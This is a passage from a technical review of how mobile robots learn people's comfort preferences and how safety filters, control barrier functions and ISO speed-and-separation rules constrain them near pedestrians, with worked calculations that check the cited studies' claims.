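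A strict rater may use the slider differently or dislike having robots nearby. Someone who walks with a stick might also give every close pass a low score because they can't step aside quickly. Their ratings would be consistent and well founded, but if most other raters cared more about efficiency, they would be dropped from the dataset for disagreeing. The final score would then reflect the preferences of people who broadly agree with each other, and its error against their average would be small partly because the others had been removed.

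The paper does not report how many of the 12 people failed each test. But the team published the ratings with the raters' age, gender and country, so other researchers could check whether the removed raters agreed with one another. If they did, they were a minority with a different taste rather than careless.

### Labels from a formula

Some researchers avoid disagreement between raters by not asking people at all. In Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), *SPLC*, a formula generates the preferences. The method takes two segments from recordings of a simulated robot in a crowd and computes the probability that a person would prefer each one:

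- If only one segment contains a collision, the other gets 0.9.
- Otherwise, the segment in which the robot got further towards its goal gets 0.7.
- If the progress is equal, both get 0.5.

In the last two cases, the formula then shifts probability away from the segment in which the robot spent more time too close to people. The shift is 0.1 × tanh(d / r), where d is the difference in exposure between the two segments and r is the range of exposures in the data. Since d / r cannot exceed 1, the shift is at most about 0.08.

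Closeness to people can therefore never outweigh progress. If one segment takes the robot a centimetre further than another but keeps it uncomfortably close to someone throughout, that segment still gets at least 0.62. In the corridor, the fast, narrow pass would always beat the slow, wide one, because the robot gets further in the same time.

A reward model then learns from 2,000 such labels using the Bradley–Terry formula. Chen and colleagues designed the labels by hand, although they say the method avoids designing a reward by hand. A label of 0.9 trains the model to score two segments ln 9, or 2.2 points, apart, and a label of 0.7 trains it to score them 0.85 points apart. The hand-designed labels therefore set how much a collision counts relative to progress, which was supposed to be learned from human preferences.

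The researchers compared SPLC with a hand-written reward and with a reward model based on human preferences. They used each reward in three established methods for training a robot from recorded data. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal in 500 simulated tests.

| Training method | Hand-written reward | Human preferences | SPLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 93.4% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| CQL | 36.4% | 82.6% | 95.4% |
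| TD3BC | 82.4% | 62.2% | 90.6% |

SPLC did best every time, although with IQL its lead over the hand-written reward was only six tests out of 500. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results for human preferences to the subjectivity of annotators and conclude that their formula captures social norms better. But they measured only success, collisions, timeouts and travel time, which are close to what the formula rewards. If the annotators had favoured slower, gentler trajectories, that preference would have led to worse results on these measures. The researchers also ran SPLC on a real robot among five pedestrians but report no comfort ratings.

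### Ratings from the person beside the robot

In *Predicting Human Perceptions of Robot Performance during Navigation Tasks* (2025, first released as a preprint in 2023), Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues collected almost 3,000 ratings from people who were taking part in the encounter themselves. Sixty people in virtual reality followed a robot guide through a busy warehouse. The robot usually drove efficiently to its goal, but at intervals it spun on the spot or went the wrong way for 20 seconds. The simulation paused shortly before and after each change, and the person rated from 1 to 5 how competent and surprising the robot was and how clear its intentions were.

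None of these three questions is about comfort, and someone can find a robot competent but still feel uneasy near it. A single factor also explained 77% of the variation in the three answers, so people may have been giving the same overall judgment each time.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether outsiders could guess these ratings. They paid 100 people online to study 120 of the recorded moments and predict what the person in virtual reality had answered, with a bonus for every correct guess. Some saw only an animation of the person's face, some a map of everyone's movements, and some both. Guesses about competence from the face alone were off by 1.74 points on average, no better than random guesses (1.73). People who saw both were off by 0.99 points on average and gave the exact answer 42% of the time.

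Even attentive spectators are therefore unreliable judges of how someone else experiences a robot, which is a problem for any dataset in which viewers rate trajectories on behalf of pedestrians. A random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, did somewhat better. It was right 52% of the time and off by 0.82 points on average. It did well when the robot mostly behaved in one way with small interruptions, while people did better in unusual situations.

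The researchers also tested models on people whose data they had kept out of training. The average F1-score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.25 for predicting the exact rating and 0.62 for predicting only whether the robot had done badly. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the score more than doubled, but the second task was also easier. If the score is an average over the possible answers, random guessing scores about 0.2 with five answers and about 0.5 with two, so the lead over guessing grew only from about 0.05 to 0.12.

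In a test on a university campus, 45 passers-by followed a real robot and answered the same questions. A model trained on these encounters scored 0.61 for detecting when new people rated the robot's competence as low, and one trained only in virtual reality scored 0.56. The scores varied widely between people, with standard deviations of 0.34 and 0.41, respectively.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a robot could use such predictions as a reward, so that a model would supply the labels for further learning instead of a person. This could go wrong if the model relies on a correlation that isn't causal. Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions*, give the example of a model that links high competence ratings to people standing close to the robot. People may have stayed close because the robot was guiding them well, in which case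 moving the robot closer would not make it seem more competent.

They therefore specified by hand which factors influence which, and used the warehouse data only to estimate how strongly. When their model predicts that a robot will seem incompetent, it searches for the smallest change in movement that should help, such as turning towards the goal instead of away from it. In an online study, these changes raised the perceived competence of poorly rated behaviour by 83%, but this does not show that someone following the robot would have felt the same improvement.

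Ratings of discomfort from people who met a real robot are much scarcer. *Bi3* (2026), a dataset from two laboratories, contains 285 survey responses from 57 people who encountered mobile robots. The survey used the discomfort and competence questions from the Robotic Social Attributes Scale. Each response covers a person's experience with one version of the robot's software rather than a single pass by the robot, so a reward model could learn which version people preferred, but not which moment made them uneasy.

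## How can a learned model account for context and for differences between people?

A reward model can only use the features it receives, however many ratings people give. Suppose the person in the corridor dislikes robots that come from behind and doesn't care how fast they drive. In the training data, the robot came from behind at 1.5 metres per second and from the front at 0.5, and the person preferred the pass from the front 88% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is a reward difference of 2 points. A model that receives the speed but not the direction will fit these choices perfectly with a weight of −2 per metre per second.

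The robot will then slow down in front of people for no benefit and give a good score to approaching them slowly from behind. Real data can have the same flaw. In the passing experiments by Neggers and colleagues, the robot overtook people only at its two highest speeds.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Irrelevant features, inconsistent answers and missing information all made it worse. Optimising the learned reward also made it worse, because the robot moved towards situations unlike the training data, where the learned reward was high but the true reward was low.

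A robot may also be unable to tell whether it is near a person or an object. In *Learning Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation with Demonstrations*, de Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz (2024) trained a simulated robot to keep away from a person, using inputs that included 30 laser distance readings and the person's position. With all the adjustable weight on keeping its distance, the robot's closest approach to the person averaged 1.18 metres. When it was retrained without the person's position, that average fell to 0.52 metres. The reward still penalised closeness to the person, but the robot could not distinguish a person from a box by the laser readings.

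### Teaching a missing feature

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, had people teach a robot arm the features it lacked. In their example, the arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop and the person pushes it aside. The method then has four steps:

1. The robot checks whether its known features can explain the push. It assumes that people choose a trajectory with a probability proportional to exp(β · reward) and estimates β from the correction. A β close to zero means that the push looks random under every weighting of the known features, so one is probably missing.
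2. The person provides "feature traces" by moving the arm from a place where the feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to a place where it no longer matters.
3. A neural network learns a value between 0 and 1 that falls along each trace. Every pair of positions on a trace serves as a Bradley–Terry comparison. The network also learns to give all starting points similar values, and likewise all end points.
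4. The robot adds the new feature to its reward, uses the original push to set the weight, and plans a new trajectory.

A few traces provide many comparisons, though pairs from the same trace are far from independent. Traces in the tests with an expert had 39 positions on average. Ten traces of that length give 7,410 ordered pairs, plus 90 pairs of start or end points.

Twelve people with technical backgrounds then tried the method on a simulated arm. They gave ten traces for each of three features: height above the table, distance from the laptop, and closeness to a person, weighted more heavily in front of the person than at their side. The learned features were much more accurate than an untrained network and not significantly worse than features an expert taught (p = 0.096). Rewards built on the learned features were more accurate than a reward that a network learned from expert demonstrations,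 although an expert still provided the corrections that set the weights.

The researchers had told participants which features to teach. Bobu and colleagues doubt that people would know how to teach something as abstract as comfort. Someone could move the delivery robot away until they felt at ease, but the trace would not show whether distance, speed or direction had made them comfortable. These are probably easier to teach separately. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), an extension of the method, has people teach every feature before demonstrating how to combine them.

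### Learning from similarity

People can't always name the features that matter to them. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore showed people three trajectories and asked which two were most similar. Someone who sees a slow pass from behind, a fast pass from behind and a slow pass from the front may group the two from behind, which would suggest that direction matters to them even if they never mention it.

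A neural network turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers, its representation. For trajectories A and P, which the person grouped together, and N, the odd one out, the training loss is

loss = max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0),

where d is the squared distance between two representations and α is the margin by which the odd one out should be further away. The program adds the same term with A and P swapped. If α is 1, d(A, P) is 0.8 and d(A, N) is 1.1, the loss is 0.7, and training pulls A and P together and pushes N away. The robot can then learn a separate reward for each person on top of the shared representation, using ordinary comparisons.

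Ten people each answered 100 similarity questions about a simulated arm near a table and a laptop. The representation learned from these answers predicted the two relevant features twice as well as an untrained network's representation. Each person then made 100 comparisons based on an assigned scenario, such as smoke in the kitchen that required the arm to stay high. Rewards learned on the shared representation predicted these choices better than rewards learned on the untrained network. The advantage was about as large when the researchers left out the similarity answers of the person whose choices they were predicting, so a robot might be able to use a representation learned from other people.

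However, the improvement was much smaller than in simulation. Some participants struggled when both features changed at once, so their answers may have depended partly on which feature they cared about more. The method also needs a lot of data. In a simulation with four relevant features, training on 100 similarity questions alone gave results no better than chance.

In the same simulations, networks that had first learned from preference comparisons often did worse on new preferences than untrained networks. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the trained networks had learned features that only correlated with what people wanted.

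Newer methods try to find what the robot doesn't know before asking for more data. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot looks for features that the demonstrations left uncertain and asks for more demonstrations of them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses comparisons for the same purpose.

People can also describe what is wrong in words. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which uses a language model to add missing features, broaden narrow ones and remove irrelevant ones. If a person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX can add distance to the laptop as a feature and then broaden it to cover all electronics. On simulated navigation tasks, an earlier method that can only add features scored 1.00, the best possible, when a feature was missing, 0.95 when one was irrelevant, but only 0.59 when one was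 too narrow. Broadening is the riskiest edit, because the language model has to infer how far the person's concern extends.

### Features that matter more in some situations

A passing distance that is comfortable for someone with empty hands may be too small when the same person is carrying a tray of full cups. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) argue in *Context Matters* that people's underlying preferences often stay the same in such cases, while the importance of a feature changes. For example, someone may always want the robot to avoid heat, but its distance from a stove matters only when the stove is on.

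One method learns a "calibrated" version of each feature that depends on the rest of the situation. For example, when a stove is off, every distance from it gets the same value. A person teaches this by comparing two situations and choosing the one in which the robot better respects a single feature, or by answering that there is no difference. The robot then uses ordinary comparisons to learn how to weigh the calibrated features.

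In tests with simulated people, the method needed a tenth as many comparisons as earlier methods to reach the same accuracy. With 5 to 10 comparisons, it was up to 15% more accurate than they were. These counts don't include the answers needed to learn the features, which numbered 100 in one experiment. Twelve people also taught the robot in person, and they differed in how they thought context should affect its behaviour.

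### Changing the weights without retraining

A robot trained by reinforcement learning normally learns to maximise one fixed reward. If a person wants more room, the engineers have to change the reward's weights and train the robot again. De Heuvel and colleagues avoided this by giving the robot the weights as part of its input and varying them during training, a method called multi-objective reinforcement learning. The robot learned a range of driving styles, and a user can switch between them as it drives.

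Reaching the goal and avoiding collisions always count fully. The adjustable weights apply to saving time, imitating a demonstration and keeping away from the person. Time costs 10 points per step. At a distance d below 2 metres, the penalty for closeness is

10 · ((2 − d) / 1.7)² per step.

The centres come within 0.95 metres of each other in the narrow corridor pass, where the distance penalty is 3.8, and within 1.65 metres in the wide one, where it is 0.4. With a weight of 0.8 on distance and 0.2 on time, the total penalty for a step at the closest point is 5.0 in the narrow pass and 2.3 in the wide one. With the weights reversed, the totals are 8.8 and 8.1, so the extra room hardly justifies a longer route.

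In simulated tests with one person and a few boxes, the robot reached its goal every time without a collision. When it had to keep away from the person, it sometimes drove closer to the boxes. But the robot only loses a large number of points for a collision, so avoiding one is still a soft objective.

### From a spoken request to a weight

People may want a robot to weight its objectives differently in a kitchen than in a supermarket, but they don't think of their preferences as weights. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sets the weights from what people say. A vision-language model first identifies from images the type of room, the lighting, the objects and whether anyone is there. A language model then turns the user's request into a written rule for such situations, and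 the user can read and change the rule. Another language model converts the rules for the current scene into weights for efficiency, distance from objects, distance from people, and speed.

The researchers tested the system on a real robot five times per condition. The table shows averages for runs without a request and for runs in which the robot had to stay as far from people as possible.

| Place | Distance to person, no request (m) | Distance, with request (m) | Speed, no request (m/s) | Speed, with request (m/s) |
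|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 1.01 | 1.25 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Home | 1.42 | 2.01 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Supermarket | 0.94 | 1.23 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The robot left more room in all three places, but it also drove more slowly, although the request concerned only distance. Other requests had side effects too. When the researchers asked for efficiency in the home, the path shortened from 3.26 to 2.96 metres, but the average speed fell from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second. At those speeds, the trip took about 33 seconds instead of about 14. Sethuraman and colleagues count the shorter path as a success and do not discuss the longer travel time.

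The system is also slow to adapt to a new situation. Describing the scene takes 9.6 seconds on average and computing the weights takes another 3.3, which together is about as long as an ordinary run in the office. Meanwhile, the robot keeps driving with the old weights. At 0.5 metres per second, the delivery robot would travel more than 6 metres before the new weights took effect, so it could pass the person by the wall with weights meant for an empty corridor.

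Mistakes in the description also affect the weights. On 70 test photographs, the chosen vision-language model named the room correctly 98.6% of the time but found only 53.6% of the objects. Sethuraman and colleagues warn that the weights could change unexpectedly if the model misses a person or detects one who isn't there. Requests that conflict with earlier rules are another weakness, and the researchers suggest that the robot ask the user about them.

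They also asked 24 people to state preferences for pictures of rooms and then judge the resulting rules. Participants rated the rules from the better of two language models 6.35 out of 7 for ease of interpretation. However, the robot did not carry out their preferences, so the ratings don't show whether its motion would have made them more comfortable.

### One number for each person

Two people in the same corridor may want a robot to move differently. Fitting a separate reward model to each person would take more labels than most people are willing to give. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) argues that separate models become highly unstable when each person provides only a few inconsistent labels, and it starts with a representation shared by everyone.

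The Generalized Safety Index needs even less data, since it describes a person with a single number, ρ. Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *FRESHR-GSI*, introduced the index to assess how safe people are around mobile robots. For a robot that approaches a person, it is

GSI = [(d − v² / 2A − D_min) / (D_max − D_min)]^ρ,

limited to the range from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). Here d is the distance, v is the speed of approach and A is the robot's maximum braking, so v² / 2A is its stopping distance. D_min and D_max are usually 0.46 and 3.7 metres, the edges of Hall's intimate and public zones. The researchers recommend a ρ of 1 for assessing safety, a higher value for more cautious robots, and a lower one around people who are at ease with robots.

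If the delivery robot is 2 metres away and approaching at 0.5 metres per second, its stopping distance is about 0.06 metres. The number in brackets is then (2 − 0.06 − 0.46) / 3.24, or about 0.46. The index is 0.80 with a ρ of 0.29 and 0.47 with a ρ of 0.97.

A single exponent for each person cannot capture much of how people differ. Raising two numbers between 0 and 1 to the same positive power never changes which is larger, so at any moment the index ranks two situations in the same order for everyone. It cannot represent one person who mainly dislikes speed and another who mainly dislikes closeness. The exponent matters only when the robot compares the index with a threshold, averages it over time or weighs it against another objective.

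The full version of the index also reduces the danger for people who are not directly ahead:

directional GSI = 1 − (1 − GSI) · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the robot's heading and the person. When the robot is level with the person in the corridor, θ is 90 degrees, the cosine is 0 and the index is 1. The robot would get a perfect score at the closest point of the fast, narrow pass.

For a group, the index is close to the lowest individual value, so it reflects the person at greatest risk. If three people have values of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.4, the index is about 0.41, while the average is 0.67.

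### Did the people who felt less safe tolerate more?

Pandey and colleagues fitted ρ to individual people in their evacuation experiment. The 61 participants were either bystanders or carried by the robot, and each experienced three driving modes twice: slow autonomous driving, fast autonomous driving, and remote control at an intermediate speed. The researchers then chose the ρ for each person that brought the index closest to that person's safety ratings of the robot's approach.

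The average ρ was 0.29 for the people the robot carried and 0.97 for the bystanders. Pandey and colleagues interpret a low ρ as tolerance for closeness and suggest that the carried group felt safer. But that group rated its overall safety more than a point lower on the seven-point scale than the bystanders did. Elsewhere in the paper, they conclude that the bystanders felt safer, which fits the ratings.

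This may be because ρ depends on the distance as well as the rating. The average index was 0.85 for the carried group and 0.94 for the bystanders. Solving the formula for the number in brackets, using the average values of ρ, gives about 0.57 and 0.94, which correspond to about 2.3 and 3.5 metres if the stopping distance is ignored. This estimate is rough because it uses averages, but it suggests that the robot came closer to the people it had to collect. They felt less safe than the bystanders, but safer than the formula predicts at that distance when ρ is 1, so their fitted ρ was low.

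They may have been more tolerant, or the formula may exaggerate the effect of distance. With a ρ of 1, the index keeps rising until the robot is 3.7 metres away, whereas comfort in the corridor experiments by Neggers and colleagues levelled off at about a metre. If the formula does exaggerate the effect, anyone a robot approaches closely will tend to get a low ρ. A robot that planned with these values would then leave the least room for the group that had reported feeling less safe.

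The index has a similar problem with changes over time. Between the two trials, the carried group's ratings rose while their index fell, and Pandey and colleagues took the fall in the index as a decline in perceived safety. If they fitted a single ρ per person, as the paper describes, the index can change between trials only if the measured distance or speed changes. The fall would then mean that the robot came closer or drove faster in the second trial, and people felt safer anyway.

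Even with a personal ρ, the index correlated only moderately with the overall safety ratings (0.51 for the carried group and 0.45 for the bystanders), so it accounted for about 26% and 20% of the variation. It would probably account for less in new trials, because the researchers had chosen ρ using answers from the same trials.

Pandey and colleagues also divided the participants into four or five groups by their index and suggested that a robot could adapt to a few types of people. But the five bystander groups had average indices of 0.99, 0.95, 0.89, 0.86 and 0.82, with no obvious break between them, and one group had only two members. The index also depends on how the robot drove, so the groups may partly reflect differences between runs.

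The index can also give a higher score to a planner that takes less account of people. In simulations for *FRESHR-GSI*, a planner designed to move considerately around people scored 0.73 on average, while an ordinary planner that treats people as obstacles scored 0.82. Pandey and colleagues explain that the considerate planner can pass close to people without entering their intimate zone, whereas the ordinary one keeps out of the wider social zone. A considerate planner may make up for the smaller distance by moving more predictably or showing earlier which side it will pass on, but the index has no feature for either. Nobody rated the two planners, so it is unclear whether people would feel less safe around the considerate one or whether the index only leaves out what they would like about it.

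## What does a formal safety constraint guarantee?

Any of the comfort models described so far can make wrong predictions about a person, so engineers don't rely on them to prevent collisions. Instead, they specify a condition the robot must satisfy and try to prove that it always will. The proof's value depends on the condition and on their assumptions about the robot and the people near it.

### Safe sets and control barrier functions

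*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) describes a widely used method. It starts with a function h of the robot's state, which includes its position and anything else that affects its motion. The safe set contains every state in which h is zero or more. In this field, a controller is "safe" if it makes this set forward invariant, meaning that a robot that starts in the set stays in it.

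Suppose the person in the corridor stands still while the delivery robot drives straight towards them, and the robot must keep a gap of at least 0.5 metres. If the gap is d metres, then h = d − 0.5.

In the 1940s, Nagumo proved that a set like this is forward invariant exactly when h never decreases at the set's edge. But his condition doesn't restrict the approach. The robot could drive at full speed until the gap was exactly 0.5 metres, and would then have to stop instantly. A control barrier function restricts the approach as well, by requiring that

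dh/dt ≥ −α·h

everywhere. Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number. The closer the robot gets to the edge, the more slowly it may approach it.

If engineers can set the robot's speed directly, h falls at exactly the speed of approach v, so the condition becomes v ≤ α·(d − 0.5). With α = 1 per second, the robot may approach at 1.0 metre per second from 1.5 metres away, but at only 0.3 metres per second from 0.8 metres away. If it always drives at the limit, then

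h(t) = h(0) · exp(−αt).

If the gap starts at 1.5 metres, it is 0.87 metres after one second and 0.55 metres after three, and it never reaches 0.5. A slower robot keeps a larger gap, so the condition holds for every speed the limit allows.

The number α determines how early the robot slows down. At 1.5 metres, an α of 0.5 allows a speed of 0.5 metres per second, and an α of 2 allows 2 metres per second. Both values keep the same minimum gap, so engineers can choose α for other reasons, including what users prefer.

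The condition also applies outside the safe set. If the gap has shrunk to 0.4 metres, h is −0.1 and the robot must back away at 0.1 metres per second or more. Ames and colleagues consider this important in practice, because noise and modelling errors can push a robot out of the set.

Safety means that bad things never happen, while liveness means that good things eventually do. A delivery robot that stays parked at the end of a corridor is safe in this sense, but it fails the liveness requirement because it never delivers its parcel.

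### The safety filter

A safety filter enforces the condition without replacing the program that drives the robot. The program proposes a command, and the filter carries out the permitted command closest to it:

minimise |u − u_proposed|², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α·h,

where u is the command. If the robot is 0.8 metres from the person and the program proposes to approach at 0.2 metres per second, the filter changes nothing. If the program proposes 0.8, the filter reduces it to 0.3.

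The filter can also change the robot's direction. Suppose a robot that can move in any direction is 0.8 metres from a person, and its program proposes moving at 0.8 metres per second towards the person and 0.4 sideways. The filter cuts the speed towards the person to 0.3 metres per second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The robot now heads 53 degrees off the straight line to the person instead of 27.

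The program that proposes actions can be an unverified neural network, because the proof concerns only the filter. The filter itself must be exact. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) offer a learned approximation of their filter for computers too slow for the full calculation, but they say the formal guarantee applies only to the exact version.

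### Speed and separation monitoring

Factories use a similar method for robot arms, called speed and separation monitoring. The arm slows as a worker approaches and must be able to stop before the two touch. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a typical installation. A laser scanner monitors a protective field around the arm and a larger warning field around that. The arm runs at normal speed while both fields are empty, slows in proportion to the distance once someone enters the warning field, and stops when they reach the protective field.

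The smallest distance from which the arm can still stop in time is the protective separation distance. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

- S_h is how far the person can move before the robot has stopped.
- S_r is how far the robot moves during its reaction time, and S_s is how far it moves while braking.
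- C is how far part of the body can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) works through an example. A person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. The robot moves at 1.0 metre per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It takes 0.7 seconds to react and stop, and the person covers 1.12 metres in that time. The robot covers 0.20 metres before it brakes and 0.25 metres while braking. The last three terms add up to 0.33 metres. The required distance is 1.12 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.33, or 1.90 metres, and the person's movement accounts for more than half of it.

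Engineers can also solve the formula for the robot's speed. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, use the result

v_max = √(v_h² + (a·T)² + 2a·(d − C)) − a·T − v_h,

where v_h is the person's speed, a the robot's braking, T its reaction time, and C a single margin that covers all the uncertainty. For their robot arm, these were 1.6 metres per second, 2.5 metres per second squared, 0.15 seconds and 0.25 metres. The table compares the resulting limits with those from the corridor example.

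| Gap (m) | Barrier function, person standing still (m/s) | Separation monitoring, person approaching (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.50 | 2.08 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 1.1 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The limits are almost the same at short distances, but they guarantee different things. The barrier function preserves a gap of 0.5 metres from someone who stands still. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, their speed also reduces h, and at a distance of 1.5 metres the robot would have to move away at 0.6 metres per second. Separation monitoring accounts for the person's walking but guarantees only that the arm has stopped before they reach it, so they can still walk into the stationary arm.

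Parma and colleagues combined the two methods. Their barrier function h is the smallest distance predicted during an emergency stop, minus the margin C. The prediction uses the person's measured acceleration instead of assuming a constant speed. In a simulation of just over four hours, an arm with conventional monitoring completed 41 laps of its task because it kept stopping. With the barrier function and limited freedom to leave its path, the arm completed 789 laps and reached 93% of its waypoints. An arm that could swerve freely completed 994 laps but reached only 63% of its waypoints, and it swung into the worker's area.

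### The current standard

In February 2025, ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots (ISO, 2025). Part 2 incorporates most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2011 edition listed speed and separation monitoring as one of four ways for people and robots to work together, but did not explain how to implement it. The 2025 edition has a section on the method and an annex on the separation distance. The annex is normative, so anyone who claims to comply with the standard has to follow it.

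ANSI still sells the older specification, bundled with the 2025 editions in its *Collaborative Industrial Robotic Package*, and an ISO product page describes it as a complement to them. In Europe, national standards bodies have until March 2027 to withdraw conflicting standards, according to the foreword in ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-2* (2025), the Slovak edition. Compliance with the standard creates a legal presumption that a machine meets the corresponding requirements of EU machinery law only after the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal.

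The standard does not cover the delivery robot in a public corridor, because it applies to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, where the people near the robot are working adults. Its formula could still help the designers of a delivery robot, but a child or someone running for a lift may not move as the formula assumes.

### Worst-case and statistical guarantees

The worst-case guarantees described so far hold for every movement the assumptions allow, however unlikely. This can make a robot very cautious among pedestrians, since almost anyone could suddenly step into its path. A statistical guarantee instead limits how often the robot may fail in situations like those in a set of test data.

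Conformal prediction is one way to obtain such a guarantee. Suppose a program predicts where pedestrians will be one second later, and engineers record its errors in 99 encounters. The 95th smallest error is 0.3 metres. If the next encounter is drawn from the same population, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked by size, so the probability that it is at most 0.3 metres is at least 95%. Engineers can add 0.3 metres to the robot's safety margin without knowing why the program makes mistakes.

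Engineers can apply the same idea to whole encounters by counting how many end badly. If k of N random test runs are unsafe, they can certify a failure rate of at most ε with confidence 1 − β, provided that

the sum over i = 0 to k of (N choose i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β.

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true failure rate were ε. With no failures in 1,000 runs and β set to one in 100,000, the smallest ε that satisfies the condition is about 1.15%, so the runs certify a success rate of only about 98.85%, with 99.999% confidence.

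### A filter that learns about the person

*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) uses this method to certify a filter that becomes less restrictive as it gathers evidence about the person. In the paper's simulation, a car meets someone crossing the road, either on foot or on a Segway, who is heading for one of nine destinations. Both the pedestrian and the Segway rider can move at up to 0.75 metres per second along one axis, but the pedestrian can reach 2 metres per second along the other and the rider 8.

 

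The car keeps a probability for each possibility and updates it as the person moves. The filter guards against every movement the person could make under any possibility with a probability of at least 0.2. Once the probability that the person is riding a Segway falls below 0.2, the filter no longer guards against a speed of 8 metres per second. In the worked example for separation monitoring, reducing the person's assumed top speed from 8 to 2 metres per second would cut the required distance from 6.4 to 2.2 metres.

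Hu compared this belief-space filter with one that considers only physical positions and speeds. In 1,000 simulated encounters with a person trained to cause trouble, the car stayed safe in 94.3% with the belief-space filter and 77.7% with the other. It finished its task within ten seconds in 99.8% with the belief-space filter and 37.6% with the other. Some of the encounters in which the car finished with the belief-space filter were evidently unsafe, since it finished more often than it stayed safe.

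Neither filter has a worst-case proof. Exact methods compute the robot's best response to the person's most dangerous movement in every state, but they become impractical beyond about seven variables. The simulation has 18, so Hu's filter uses a neural network to approximate the answer.

Hu therefore certified the filter statistically. Of 20,000 new runs, 438 were unsafe, which gives a certified safety level of 97.34% with β at one in 100,000. Most failures came from wrong inferences about the person. In 475 runs the person moved in a way the filter had ruled out, and 338 of these (71%) were unsafe, compared with about 0.5% of the remaining runs.

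Because of this, Hu trained a classifier to predict at the start of an encounter whether the inference would be reliable. The classifier rejected 4.67% of test cases. Of 20,000 runs it accepted, 107 were unsafe, and the certified level rose to 99.21%. Part of this gain comes from excluding the hardest encounters, in which the car must hand control to a human driver or switch to a more cautious filter. But without the classifier, Hu had to restrict the safe set everywhere to reach the same level, and the car then rejected many more encounters.

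If a delivery robot were certified at 99.21% and met 200 people a day, the guarantee would still allow an average of 1.6 unsafe encounters a day. Real pedestrians seldom try to confuse a robot, so the actual number might be much lower, but the certificate covers only the simulated person used in the tests. It also holds only if the filter doesn't change how people behave. Someone who learns that the robot always gives way may start stepping in front of it, and the test runs would then no longer represent its real encounters.

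### What the guarantees assume

Every guarantee depends on a model of how the robot responds to commands. If the delivery robot drives up to 0.1 metres per second faster than its filter commands, the barrier function with α = 1 preserves a gap of only 0.4 metres instead of 0.5. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows more generally that, with disturbances, the robot stays within a somewhat larger set than the intended one. In the separation example, halving the braking deceleration to 1 metre per second squared raises the required distance from 1.90 to 2.95 metres. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* notes that heat, payload, wear and the floor surface all change the braking during operation. Walking robots are harder still to model because their stopping time depends on where they are in their stride, as *Toward Certified Functional Safety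 for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out.

The guarantee also requires a bound on sensing error. If the sensor overestimates the gap by 0.1 metres, the robot may again come within 0.4 metres of the person. Designers who know the largest possible error can add it to the margin, but no margin protects a person whom the sensor fails to detect.

A worst-case guarantee also needs a bound on how the person can move. In a test with a real arm, Parma and colleagues found that h sometimes fell below zero when someone moved quickly towards the arm. The arm could not reverse fast enough, so for short periods it kept moving towards the person even inside the minimum distance. They suggest a larger margin. Their conclusion that the method "mathematically guarantees safety" therefore holds only if the person moves as the model predicts and the arm can react in time.

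Finally, the robot needs enough control authority, meaning that its motors and brakes can meet the condition. A robot that drives at the corridor limit has to brake at α times its speed. With α = 1 and a top speed of 2.2 metres per second, this is 2.2 metres per second squared, slightly more than the 2 at which the delivery robot can brake. With α = 4, the robot could drive at top speed until it was 1.05 metres from the person, but it needs 1.21 metres to stop, so it would hit them at about 0.8 metres per second, even though its filter had commanded a safe speed at every moment.

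The error is to assume that engineers can set the speed directly. If the command sets the acceleration instead, it does not immediately change how fast the gap shrinks, so a filter cannot enforce the simple condition, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains. Engineers can solve this by including the braking distance in h, as separation monitoring does. Safety conditions and motor limits can also conflict, leaving no permitted command. For some simple systems, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check in advance whether this will happen.

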